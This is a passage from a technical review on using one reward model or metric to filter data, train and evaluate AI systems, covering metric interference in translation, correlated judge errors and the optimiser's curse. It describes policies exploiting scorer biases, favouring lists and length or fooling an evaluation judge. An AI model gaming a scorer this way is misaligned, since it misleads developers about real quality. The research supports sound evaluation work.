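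Qwen 3.7 Plus was far better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at picking the best solution, but at a threshold of 8, which the team used in practice, the solutions Qwen kept had a slightly lower average score (0.595 against 0.611). The team highlights this reversal, but the evidence for it is weak. If individual test scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, averages over some 120 solutions have a standard error of nearly 0.03, which is larger than the difference of 0.016. At the other three thresholds, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the better set.

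A fixed threshold also doesn't compare the judges on equal terms. At a threshold of 8, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 118 solutions and Qwen 3.7 Plus kept 129, so DeepSeek's small advantage may come only from being stricter. A fairer test would have each judge keep the same number of solutions, as Poolwise does. The table still shows that large differences in ranking ability mattered little for filtering. Best-of-n accuracy varied by 16 percentage points between the four judges, but the average quality of the solutions they kept at a threshold of 8 varied by only 0.02.

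#### Fine-tuning on the filtered data

The Qwen Team also trained a model on filtered data. A strong in-house model wrote software projects from descriptions. Simple rules removed empty, broken and timed-out attempts, and the same model then judged the remaining 19,050. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on three versions of the data. It had scored 11.41 before training.

| Training data | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
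|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 (at step 426) | – |
| Judge's score of 8 or more | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 (at step 426) | – |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

With the same amount of data, filtering raised the final score by 1.91 points over random selection. Training on the full dataset gave the highest score, but took about 40% more steps. The full-dataset score also fell by 2 points between steps 300 and 450 before rising by 3.6, so a 1.91-point difference between two final checkpoints could be partly chance. None of the four judges in the comparison produced the filtered data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the best ranker among them would have produced the best training set.

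In a separate experiment, the team used feedback from real users to mark the parts of coding sessions that had gone badly. Fine-tuning on all of the data gave an average of 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the badly rated parts lowered this to 37.2%, while keeping them at 80% of their normal weight raised it to 44.4%. Halving their weight gave the worst result, 35.1%, so the effect of weighting is irregular. Still, the results suggest that text with a low score can contain something worth learning.

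### Quality against quantity

Developers of language models faced this trade-off long before they began filtering with reward models. To select web pages for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary pages from a higher-quality collection, then discarded about 98.7% of the data. OpenAI used the classifier's score as a measure of quality, although the classifier had learned only to recognise text that resembled the collection.

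In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested how far such filtering should go. Gao used a similar classifier to build several training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents depending on the set. Each set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering didn't mean less training data. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

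Average accuracy rose at first, then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao argues that strong selection favours pages that merely look like the reference collection. As evidence, the share of book-like text in the filtered data stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. The filter was removing whole subjects and styles, as a reward model does when its scores for one kind of prompt are too low. Some of the 13 tasks showed no clear trend, and the experiment used only one simple classifier.

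*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) tested filters that score how well an image matches its caption. These models can also classify images. The researchers filtered the same pool with different models, trained a new model on each filtered set and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. A filter model's own ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selections. One filter model was as good a filter as OpenAI's models, even though its ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

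The quality of the filter model's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues gradually replaced a clean set of 10 million captioned images with unfiltered web data. The models trained on it became steadily worse at classifying images, but their value as filters fell sharply with even a little unfiltered data. Testing the models only on their original task would have missed most of this damage.

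Later work on web text supports both filtering and Gao's warning about it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved results on most kinds of question by 1% to 6%, even though they removed data. But the benefit was hard to predict. Questions on academic and biomedical subjects gained the most, although the quality classifier ranked text from those fields among the worst. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a reason to doubt that these classifiers measure quality itself. They give their highest scores to the documents that look least like ordinary web pages, so they favour only part of even the high-quality reference collection.

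Filtering changes which subjects the data covers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that a widely used classifier, DCLM-fastText, probably favours good prose over text related to code. Adding code chosen for its diversity gave better overall results than the quality filter alone.

#### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when developers have enough computing power. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the full sample, making many passes over the data. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation, but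 it eventually gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order.

In *TBDFiltering* (2026), by contrast, Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. The two results are compatible because the effect of a filter depends on whether computation or text is scarce. When developers have more text than they have the computation to train on, a filter helps them use that computation on the better part. When they can train on all of the text many times, a filter removes text from which the model could still have learned something. For the whole Common Crawl archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without a filter would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.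 That is roughly enough to train a model with 700 trillion parameters on a single pass through the archive, so filtering web text still makes sense in practice.

These results may not carry over to the data that reward models usually filter. A language model learns general patterns from web pages, but fine-tuning teaches it to imitate particular answers, including their mistakes. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, but say they found little of it on the web. A pool of model-written answers can easily contain a lot of such text, because a wrong answer from a capable model often looks as polished as a right one.

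## Can a scorer measure a system it helped to build?

If developers report the score of a best-of-n winner as the system's quality, any scoring error that helped the answer win also raises the reported result. Filtering and training on the same score have a similar effect, because they make the system produce more of the answers the scorer overrates.

### How selection inflates the score

Take the model that Wen and colleagues used, in which a score S is true quality Q plus an independent error E, both normally distributed, here with mean 0 and variances 1 and v. Over an unselected set of answers the errors cancel out, so the scorer measures average quality correctly. But answers with high scores tend to have both high quality and a favourable error. Among answers with score s, the averages are

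$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{1+v},\qquad \mathbb{E}[E\mid S=s]=\frac{vs}{1+v}.$$

Selection that raises average quality by g therefore raises the average score by (1 + v)g. With v = 1, or a pairwise accuracy of 75%, the reported gain is twice the real one. If this scorer picks the best of 16 answers, the chosen answers have an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. A rival system with a true quality of 2, built without the scorer's help, would score 2.00 and lose the comparison. Testing on more prompts makes the 2.50 more precise but brings it no closer to 1.25, because selection favours positive errors on every prompt.

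Developers can evaluate with a second scorer instead. If its errors also have variance v and have correlation c with the first scorer's errors, selecting on the first score raises the second score by (1 + cv)g. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, the second score rises by 1.87 for the best-of-16 system, which is still 50% more than the real gain of 1.25. The two gains would match only if c were 0.

Averaging ten such second scorers would still give 1.87, because each overstates the gain by the same expected amount. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction for panels of judges, where averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but can't correct those they all share.

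Agreement between two scorers doesn't determine c either. In this model, their scores correlate at (1 + cv)/(1 + v). A correlation of 0.75 could mean v = 1 and c = 0.5, or v = 1/3 and c = 0. The second scorer overstates the gain by half in the first case and not at all in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires some trusted measurements of quality.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this bias in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the decision-maker expects 0.85 but gets 0. Each estimate is unbiased, and the bias comes from choosing the highest. The bias shrinks as the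 options' true values get further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in the paper's simulations.

Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the model above, replacing each score s with s/(1 + v) removes the bias exactly. But developers would have to know v, and a v measured on the starting policy's answers may no longer be accurate after training.

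The curse is much weaker when developers choose between finished systems. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across 1,000 test prompts, the error in a system's mean score has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The highest mean score among three equally good systems would then overstate that system's quality by less than 0.03 on average. The overstatement can be larger if the scorer overrates a style that one of the systems uses throughout, because that error doesn't average out across prompts.

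### When quality falls as well

If the errors are normally distributed, part of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality can fall only if the errors follow a different distribution. They might have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 100 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality, and every other score is exact. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises average quality by about 1.5. Picking the highest-scoring of 256 raises the average score by about 10 but average quality by only about 0.8, because the winner is usually one of the few answers with extra points.

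Even then, the selected answers are no worse on average than unselected ones if the scorer's errors don't depend on quality, because a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Selection can lower average quality only if the scorer tends to overrate bad answers, as a verifier does when it accepts empty ones.

### Metric interference in translation

The most direct measurements come from machine translation. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to build a system and to evaluate it. The paper tests two such cases, filtering data and choosing between candidate translations, on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

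For filtering, they fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model, each on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. One copy was trained on a random sample, and each of the others on the translations that one metric scored highest. The three metrics were CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, in versions that don't need a reference translation. The three metrics' selections hardly overlapped. The table gives results for English into Chinese. It also includes COMET, a learned metric related to CometKiwi, and chrF, which counts short character sequences shared with a reference.

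| Data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gave its best score to the system trained on data that metric had selected. Nearly all the measures also rated all three filtered systems above the one trained on randomly selected data, so filtering probably did help. Using the same metrics to filter and to score makes it hard to tell which filter was best.

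Pombal and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other three directions, but in their tables the data chosen by CometKiwi gave the best results on almost every metric, including the rival metrics. From English into German, for example, xCOMET scored the system trained on CometKiwi's selection at 69.72 and the system trained on xCOMET's own selection at 63.00.

In the same direction, however, xCOMET was clearly misleading, and a team that tested only with it would have reported an improvement. The xCOMET-filtered system scored higher than the random one on xCOMET (63.00 against 61.23) but lower on COMET (65.46 against 69.34) and chrF (39.61 against 50.75).

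#### Choosing translations with a metric

In the decoding experiment, Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, generated 20 candidates for each source text. The team chose between them by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate as if the other candidates were reference translations and keeps the one with the highest average. The baseline was ordinary greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. These are the results for English into Chinese:

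| Method of choosing | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Replacing the translation model with one ten times larger raised COMET by only 0.10 under greedy decoding. When COMET was not also used to build the system, a gain of more than one point usually means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this does not hold here.

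Language models used as judges, whether prompted or fine-tuned, showed the same effect. Using Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised its own rating of them from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

The distortion is uneven across translations, which average scores don't show. When the team compared the larger model with the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET selection with greedy decoding, the figure was about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations whose chrF didn't change still gained almost two COMET points on average.

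#### Comparison with human ratings

A lower chrF score doesn't prove that a translation got worse, since a good translation may share few words with the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore used human ratings from WMT24, a yearly translation competition. For English into Chinese, they compared a 70-billion-parameter Tower model that chose translations with COMET against GPT-4, which human raters had ranked best. They calculated how far each translation scored ahead of four other systems' translations of the same text, once using COMET and once using human ratings.

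The Tower translations had a larger lead in COMET than other translations with the same lead in human rating. The human comparison covers only one language pair, but the competition's overall results are consistent with this. Automatic metrics ranked the Tower system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in every pair.

Related metrics showed a weaker form of the distortion. Choosing translations by BLEURT score also raised COMET scores relative to chrF scores, but by less than choosing them by COMET score. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75. But chrF correlates with COMET almost as strongly as MetricX does (0.67 versus 0.69), and chrF reacted quite differently. As in the model above, a correlation between scores can't separate shared errors from shared accuracy.

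#### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

The team's remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score a translation would have had if COMET hadn't been used to choose it. It learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations chosen without any metric. For the affected system, the predicted score then replaces the real one. If a translation scores 90 on COMET, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics normally get 86, its adjusted score is 86. The method needs no human ratings. The main version uses 1,000 small decision trees to predict the COMET score from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

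To test it, the team used every pair of WMT24 systems that included the Tower system and measured soft pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{SPA}=\text{average over pairs of }\;1-|p_h-p_m|.$$

Here p_h is the p-value for the hypothesis that human raters prefer the first system, and p_m is the corresponding value for the metric. A metric gets a high SPA if it ranks systems as human raters do, with similar statistical confidence.

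| Measure | All systems | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all systems, MintAdjust was no better than the COMET scores it was meant to correct. It had a small lead among the strongest systems, where the ranking matters most, but was clearly worse from English into Ukrainian, at 0.715 against COMET's 0.814. Switching to another metric didn't help either, since none beat COMET.

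A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. This was the best of 18 versions that the team compared on the same data, so the optimiser's curse applies to it too. The other metrics share some of COMET's errors, and no version of the method can subtract an error that raises all of its inputs together.

### A second scorer from the same pretraining run

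Under the model, a second scorer should be a better check when its errors are less like the first's. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

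The team used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and had the others score its picks. The table shows the average gain over a single answer for the largest reward models (3 billion parameters).

| Reward model that scored the picks | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that made the picks | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| Another from the same pretraining run | 1.96 | 1.51 |
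| One from a different pretraining run | 1.68 | 1.38 |

On summaries, reward models from the same pretraining run confirmed 89% of the gain, and those from a different run confirmed 76%. Same-run models confirmed more of the gain at all three sizes. Fine-tuning with a new seed therefore removes only part of the shared error. When two of these reward models each chose from 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they came from the same run and 40% if they didn't.

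Even the lowest figure may overstate the real gain, because every reward model was trained on the same human preferences. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with a larger reward model fitted to those preferences and with PaLM 2, a prompted judge that was not trained on them. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the PaLM 2 win rates showed more of a decline than the larger reward model's scores, which suggests that the shared preferences matter. Llama 2's second reward model shared some training data with the main ones, so it could have missed a decline for the same reason.

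Some errors appeared in every reward model. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Training on the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs produced the same trends, so comparing those models with each other would not have exposed the problem.

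### Judges from different companies also share errors

Developers often assume that a judge from another company provides an independent check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of k with mean correlation ρ is

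$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. On 51 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured error correlations among 21 judge configurations that labelled products for online shops. The mean correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

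Stronger judges may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate was higher for pairs of accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 answer pairs. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight judges. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, the average error correlation was 0.07.

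Wrong reference labels could explain part of this result. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each frontier judge independently makes a real mistake on another 4% of pairs. Every judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. The same assumption predicts a correlation of about 0.10 between a frontier judge and a much weaker one, close to the measured 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping 1% to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

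Wrong labels are a less plausible explanation for the result on a second dataset, which covers the safety of answers. The three frontier judges matched only 71% of the labels there, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Some of these "errors" may arise because the judges share a standard of safety that differs from the annotators'. If a team wants to know what people think of its system, that difference distorts the measurement just as a mistake would.

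These correlations don't estimate c directly, because they are based on right-or-wrong verdicts on fixed sets, not on the size of errors in a score. They also come from answers that were not optimised against a judge, and training can concentrate a policy's answers on the errors that judges share. Gupta and Joshi describe one such case, in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate "gold" judge used to evaluate them, with a win rate of 89.6% on a set of creative-writing prompts.

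### One scorer from filtering to evaluation

Suppose a scorer gives every answer that contains a bulleted list one undeserved point and is otherwise exact. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, a fifth of the answers in the original pool contain lists, and lists don't affect quality. For simplicity, assume also that the quality of each new model's answers varies in the same way with and without lists. The table shows the share of answers that contain lists at each stage of the scorer's use.

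| Stage | Answers with lists |
|---|---|
| Original pool | 20% |
| Filter keeps the top 30%, and a model learns to imitate them | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β = 1 | 64% |
| Best of 16 | 93% |

The filter doubles the share of lists because the extra point lifts some weaker answers over the cut-off. Reinforcement learning then starts from a fine-tuned model that produces lists at this higher rate. This matters most for rare errors, because the filter can make a trigger common enough for the policy to find.

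Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of a list by e, or about 2.7. Nearly two-thirds of the candidates that best-of-n receives already share the error, and it favours lists again. If training had gone so far that every answer contained a list, best-of-n could neither add to the error nor undo it. All 16 candidates would have the same extra point, and their scores would not reveal it.

At evaluation, lists have raised the average score by 0.73 points, which matches the rise in their share from 20% to 93%. Genuine improvements have also raised the score, but the developers see only the total, which would be the same if the scorer had no bias and quality had risen by the whole amount. Repeating the test or adding prompts would reproduce this total. A second scorer with the same preference for lists would agree with it, and the developers could easily mistake that for confirmation.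 To notice the problem, they need information from outside the scorers, such as human ratings or a count of lists. In the study of rubric rewards, the decline likewise became visible only when the judges stopped using the rubric.

Researchers have tested some of these combinations, while the case against others rests on argument:

| Jobs that share a scorer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filtering and evaluation | Pombal and colleagues tested this in four translation directions, and the metrics consistently favoured their own selections in one |
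| Choosing answers and evaluation | Pombal and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both tested this and found inflated scores |
| Training and evaluation | Eisenstein and colleagues found policies whose training objective improved while an outside score fell |
| Filtering and training | Argued from separate results on filters and on how policies find triggers |
| Training and best-of-n | Argued from separate results on each |
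| The whole sequence | Argued, since the separate experiments don't measure how the stages interact |

TranslateGemma's use of MetricX-24 is close to a complete example of a metric helping to build a system and then scoring it. Measuring how much this inflated the system's MetricX-24 score would require a matching system built with a different metric.

### Two ways to report a result

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and another to write authors' replies. Part of the reward came from POLAR-7B, a reward model that scores how closely a text matches a reference, in this case what the human reviewer or author had written. The team converted its score s into a reward of 2 tanh(s/10), then added rewards for format, use of a search tool and accurate citations. The two main test metrics were POLAR-7B itself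 and Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which was not used in training. People also compared each system's texts with the human-written ones.

| System | POLAR-7B | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: InternReviewer | −0.91 | 0.903 | 0.85 |
| Reviews: GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 0.948 | 0.90 |
| Reviews: model before training | −2.36 | 0.795 | 0.80 |
| Replies: InternAdvocate | −0.84 | 0.911 | 0.80 |
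| Replies: GPT-5.2 | −1.66 | 0.931 | 0.55 |
| Replies: model before training | −2.16 | 0.861 | 0.70 |

The trained models lead clearly on POLAR-7B, the scorer used to train them, but GPT-5.2 leads on the reranker in both tasks. Human judges agreed with the reranker on reviews and with POLAR-7B on replies, so the lead on POLAR-7B was misleading only for reviews. Training seems to have helped, since both trained models beat their starting point on all three measures. All the win rates are multiples of 0.05, and if each comes from only 20 comparisons, a difference of 0.05 is a single vote.

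The strong correlation between POLAR-7B and the reranker, which Su and colleagues treat as mutual validation, can't rule out an error that both share. Both compare a text with the same human reference, so both would underrate a good review that raised different points. The tests for format, tool use and citations also repeat the training rewards. GPT-5.2, for example, lost points on tool use mainly because it searched more often than the reward formula allowed.

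By contrast, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, kept their selection metric out of the evaluation. They generated up to 1,024 translations of each text with Qwen2.5 models and used CometKiwi to choose among them. They measured the results with two string-matching metrics, BLEU and chrF++, and several other learned metrics. Four bilingual annotators also rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 texts per model.

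| Model size | Human rating, one translation | Human rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human ratings confirm that selection with CometKiwi improved the translations at every model size. Annotators also rated the 3-billion-parameter model's translations, each selected from 1,024 candidates, above single translations from the 14-billion-parameter model. On the string-matching metrics BLEU and chrF++, however, a smaller model never overtook a larger one, no matter how many candidates it had.

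The result was different for translation into Icelandic, which the Qwen models handle poorly. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ dropped significantly for all but the largest model, and Tan and colleagues found that many of the chosen translations switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Scores on all the learned metrics kept rising, even though none of these metrics had been used to choose the translations. Leaving CometKiwi out of the evaluation did not help, because the metrics that replaced it also failed to penalize the wrong language.

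## Should one scorer do several jobs, and how can reuse be made safer?

Suppose a team uses one scorer to filter data, train a policy and evaluate the result, then discovers that the scorer overrates long answers. Correcting it once improves all three stages. With three separate scorers, the team would have more to maintain, but one of them might have exposed the error earlier.

### The case for one scorer

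Reusing a scorer avoids the need to build more of them and gives every stage the same target. With separate scorers, if the filter scores short answers higher and the training reward scores long ones higher, reinforcement learning partly undoes what the model learned from the filtered data.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge for web pages that did two jobs well. A planner model reads the page and lists the clicks, scrolls and form entries needed to test it. A server performs these actions in a real browser and records the session. A judge model then scores frames of the recording and the source code against a checklist. Training with this interactive judge as the reward led to higher test scores than training with static judges, which were given only code and screenshots. Policies trained with the static judges learned to write increasingly long code.

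The Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to choose among four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned an unfinished Qwen3.7-Plus model on the attempts it chose. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline had no fine-tuning of this kind, so part of the gain may come from training on decent attempts, whether or not the judge chose them. Both jobs compare attempts at the same task, so this result is weak evidence that the judge would work as a filter across tasks.

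Sharing a scorer also means that an improvement made for one job can help the others. The team revised the instructions for its judge of whole software projects several times, for example by telling it to test the complete program and not to repair the code it was judging. Between the first and fourth revisions, the judge's accuracy at picking the best solution rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The average test score of the solutions it kept at a threshold of 8 also rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.625.

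At a threshold of 9, however, the average fell from 0.725 to 0.624, though each average covers at most 30 solutions. The benefit was mixed even in best-of-n. The judge missed the best solution less often, but when it did, its choice scored an average of 0.27 points below the best on the tests, instead of 0.20, so the average loss per task hardly changed.

### The case for separate scorers

Separate scorers let a team choose the best one for each job. The Qwen Team compared two static judges, Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus, with human verdicts on web pages written by eight language models. Either judge would be adequate for ranking the models. Of the 28 pairs of models, Qwen3.6-Max put 25 in the same order as people did and Qwen3.7-Plus put 24 (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.71). But on 15,698 individual comparisons, Qwen3.6-Max agreed with people 34% to 36% of the time, and Qwen3.7-Plus 40%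 to 41%. Agreement below half suggests that tied scores counted as failures, but a team that needed to pick individual pages would still have reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Plus.

Separate scorers can also be used to check one another. A team that used only a static judge could have mistaken the higher scores of longer and longer code for progress. A browser test would show whether the pages worked better. However, each scorer needs its own data and validation, and the check works only where the scorers' errors differ. The case for separate scorers is therefore much stronger when one is used to build a system and the other to measure it than when both are used to build it in different ways.

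### Shared methods, separate scorers

Gehrmann takes a position between these two and argues that researchers working on metrics and those working on reward models should share their methods, but that neither kind of scorer should replace the other.

To show how little the fields share now, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in the title or abstract. Fewer than 10% of the citations crossed between the fields. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work on rewards or reinforcement learning, while 15% to 20% of those in metric papers were to other metric papers. Keywords are a rough guide, since "policy" also matches papers on robotics, but the pattern was stable across the years.

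Two small experiments test whether either field can benefit from the other's work. In the first, the old translation metric CometKiwi beat much larger language models on translations into Chinese but not on those into English. It also nearly matched the best language model on translations from English to German, ordering 68% of the hard pairs correctly against 69%, but it ordered only 59% of the German-to-English pairs correctly, against 71%.

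The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries. Gehrmann gave several language models the annotators' instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. The models' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE. The trained metric had an advantage because it had learned from these annotators' labels, so the result is weaker evidence about summaries from elsewhere.

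GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer on 89% of the summaries. The prompted models were about 70% to 74% accurate, and two such judges with independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time, so replacing one company's judge with another's would have been a poor check here.

The experiments support sharing methods, such as testing new scorers on both fields' benchmarks. They don't test what happens when one scorer replaces another, because neither experiment involved training a policy. On replacement, Gehrmann relies on Goodhart's law and on the risk of a "monoculture" in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises. Reward models also often encode one organisation's rules, for instance on which requests to refuse, while a metric needs definitions that other organisations can use. The distorted translation scores in the previous section are more direct evidence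 for keeping reward models and metrics separate.

### Building rewards from rankings

Many recent judge models compare two answers, write out their reasoning and name the better one. This works for best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual workaround is to use the probability of the judge's final verdict as the score. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one answer is than the other.

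Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, count wins instead. The judge compares the m answers sampled for a prompt, and each answer's reward is the number of others it beats, times a constant α:

$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[y_i\succ y_j].$$

In a second version, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers written by a reference policy. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a judge of the same size. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, and on MATH-500.

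| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins against the other samples | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 48.6 |

Wang and colleagues say that a training reward should preserve the order of answers and that its gaps should reflect differences in quality. Counting each answer's wins against the others preserves the order as long as the judge is right, but reflects differences in quality only roughly. Four consistently ranked answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the last is slightly worse or useless. The rewards therefore vary a lot even on prompts where all the answers are equally good and the differences are noise. Counting how many anchors each answer beats retains more information. If three answers beat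 all four anchors and the last beats none, the rewards are 4, 4, 4 and 0.

With eight anchors, the method needs 128 calls to the judge for 16 answers, or 1,024 with eight verdicts on each comparison. Comparing every pair of answers takes 120 calls, and an efficient sort takes about 64, so anchors save calls only when there are few of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores only as training rewards, and they would work poorly in other roles. When a policy's m answers to a prompt compete with one another, they always average (m − 1)/2 wins, so a plot of the reward stays flat even as the policy improves. If the ranking is consistent, the best answer to every prompt also gets the same score, so a filter applied to the whole pool can't separate good sets of answers from bad ones. Wins against fixed anchors can show progress, but scores on different prompts still depend on the quality of each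 prompt's anchors.

### Giving equally good answers the same score

A prompt often has several equally good answers, and reward models rarely score them equally. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win one, slightly above Farah, at −18.8.

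GRPO's normalisation can magnify score differences between equally good answers, so the policy learns whatever quirk separates them. This can happen even when the scorer ranks perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues consider classes of equally good answers whose average scores are one unit apart, with errors spread evenly between −½ and ½. Every better answer scores higher, but answers in the same class almost never tie. If we treat gaps smaller than ε as ties, the chance of separating answers from neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2, and the chance of recognising a true tie is ε(2 − ε). The average of the two is never above 5/6. If the errors stay within those limits, a score cut-off midway between two classes always separates them and always treats answers in the same class as tied.

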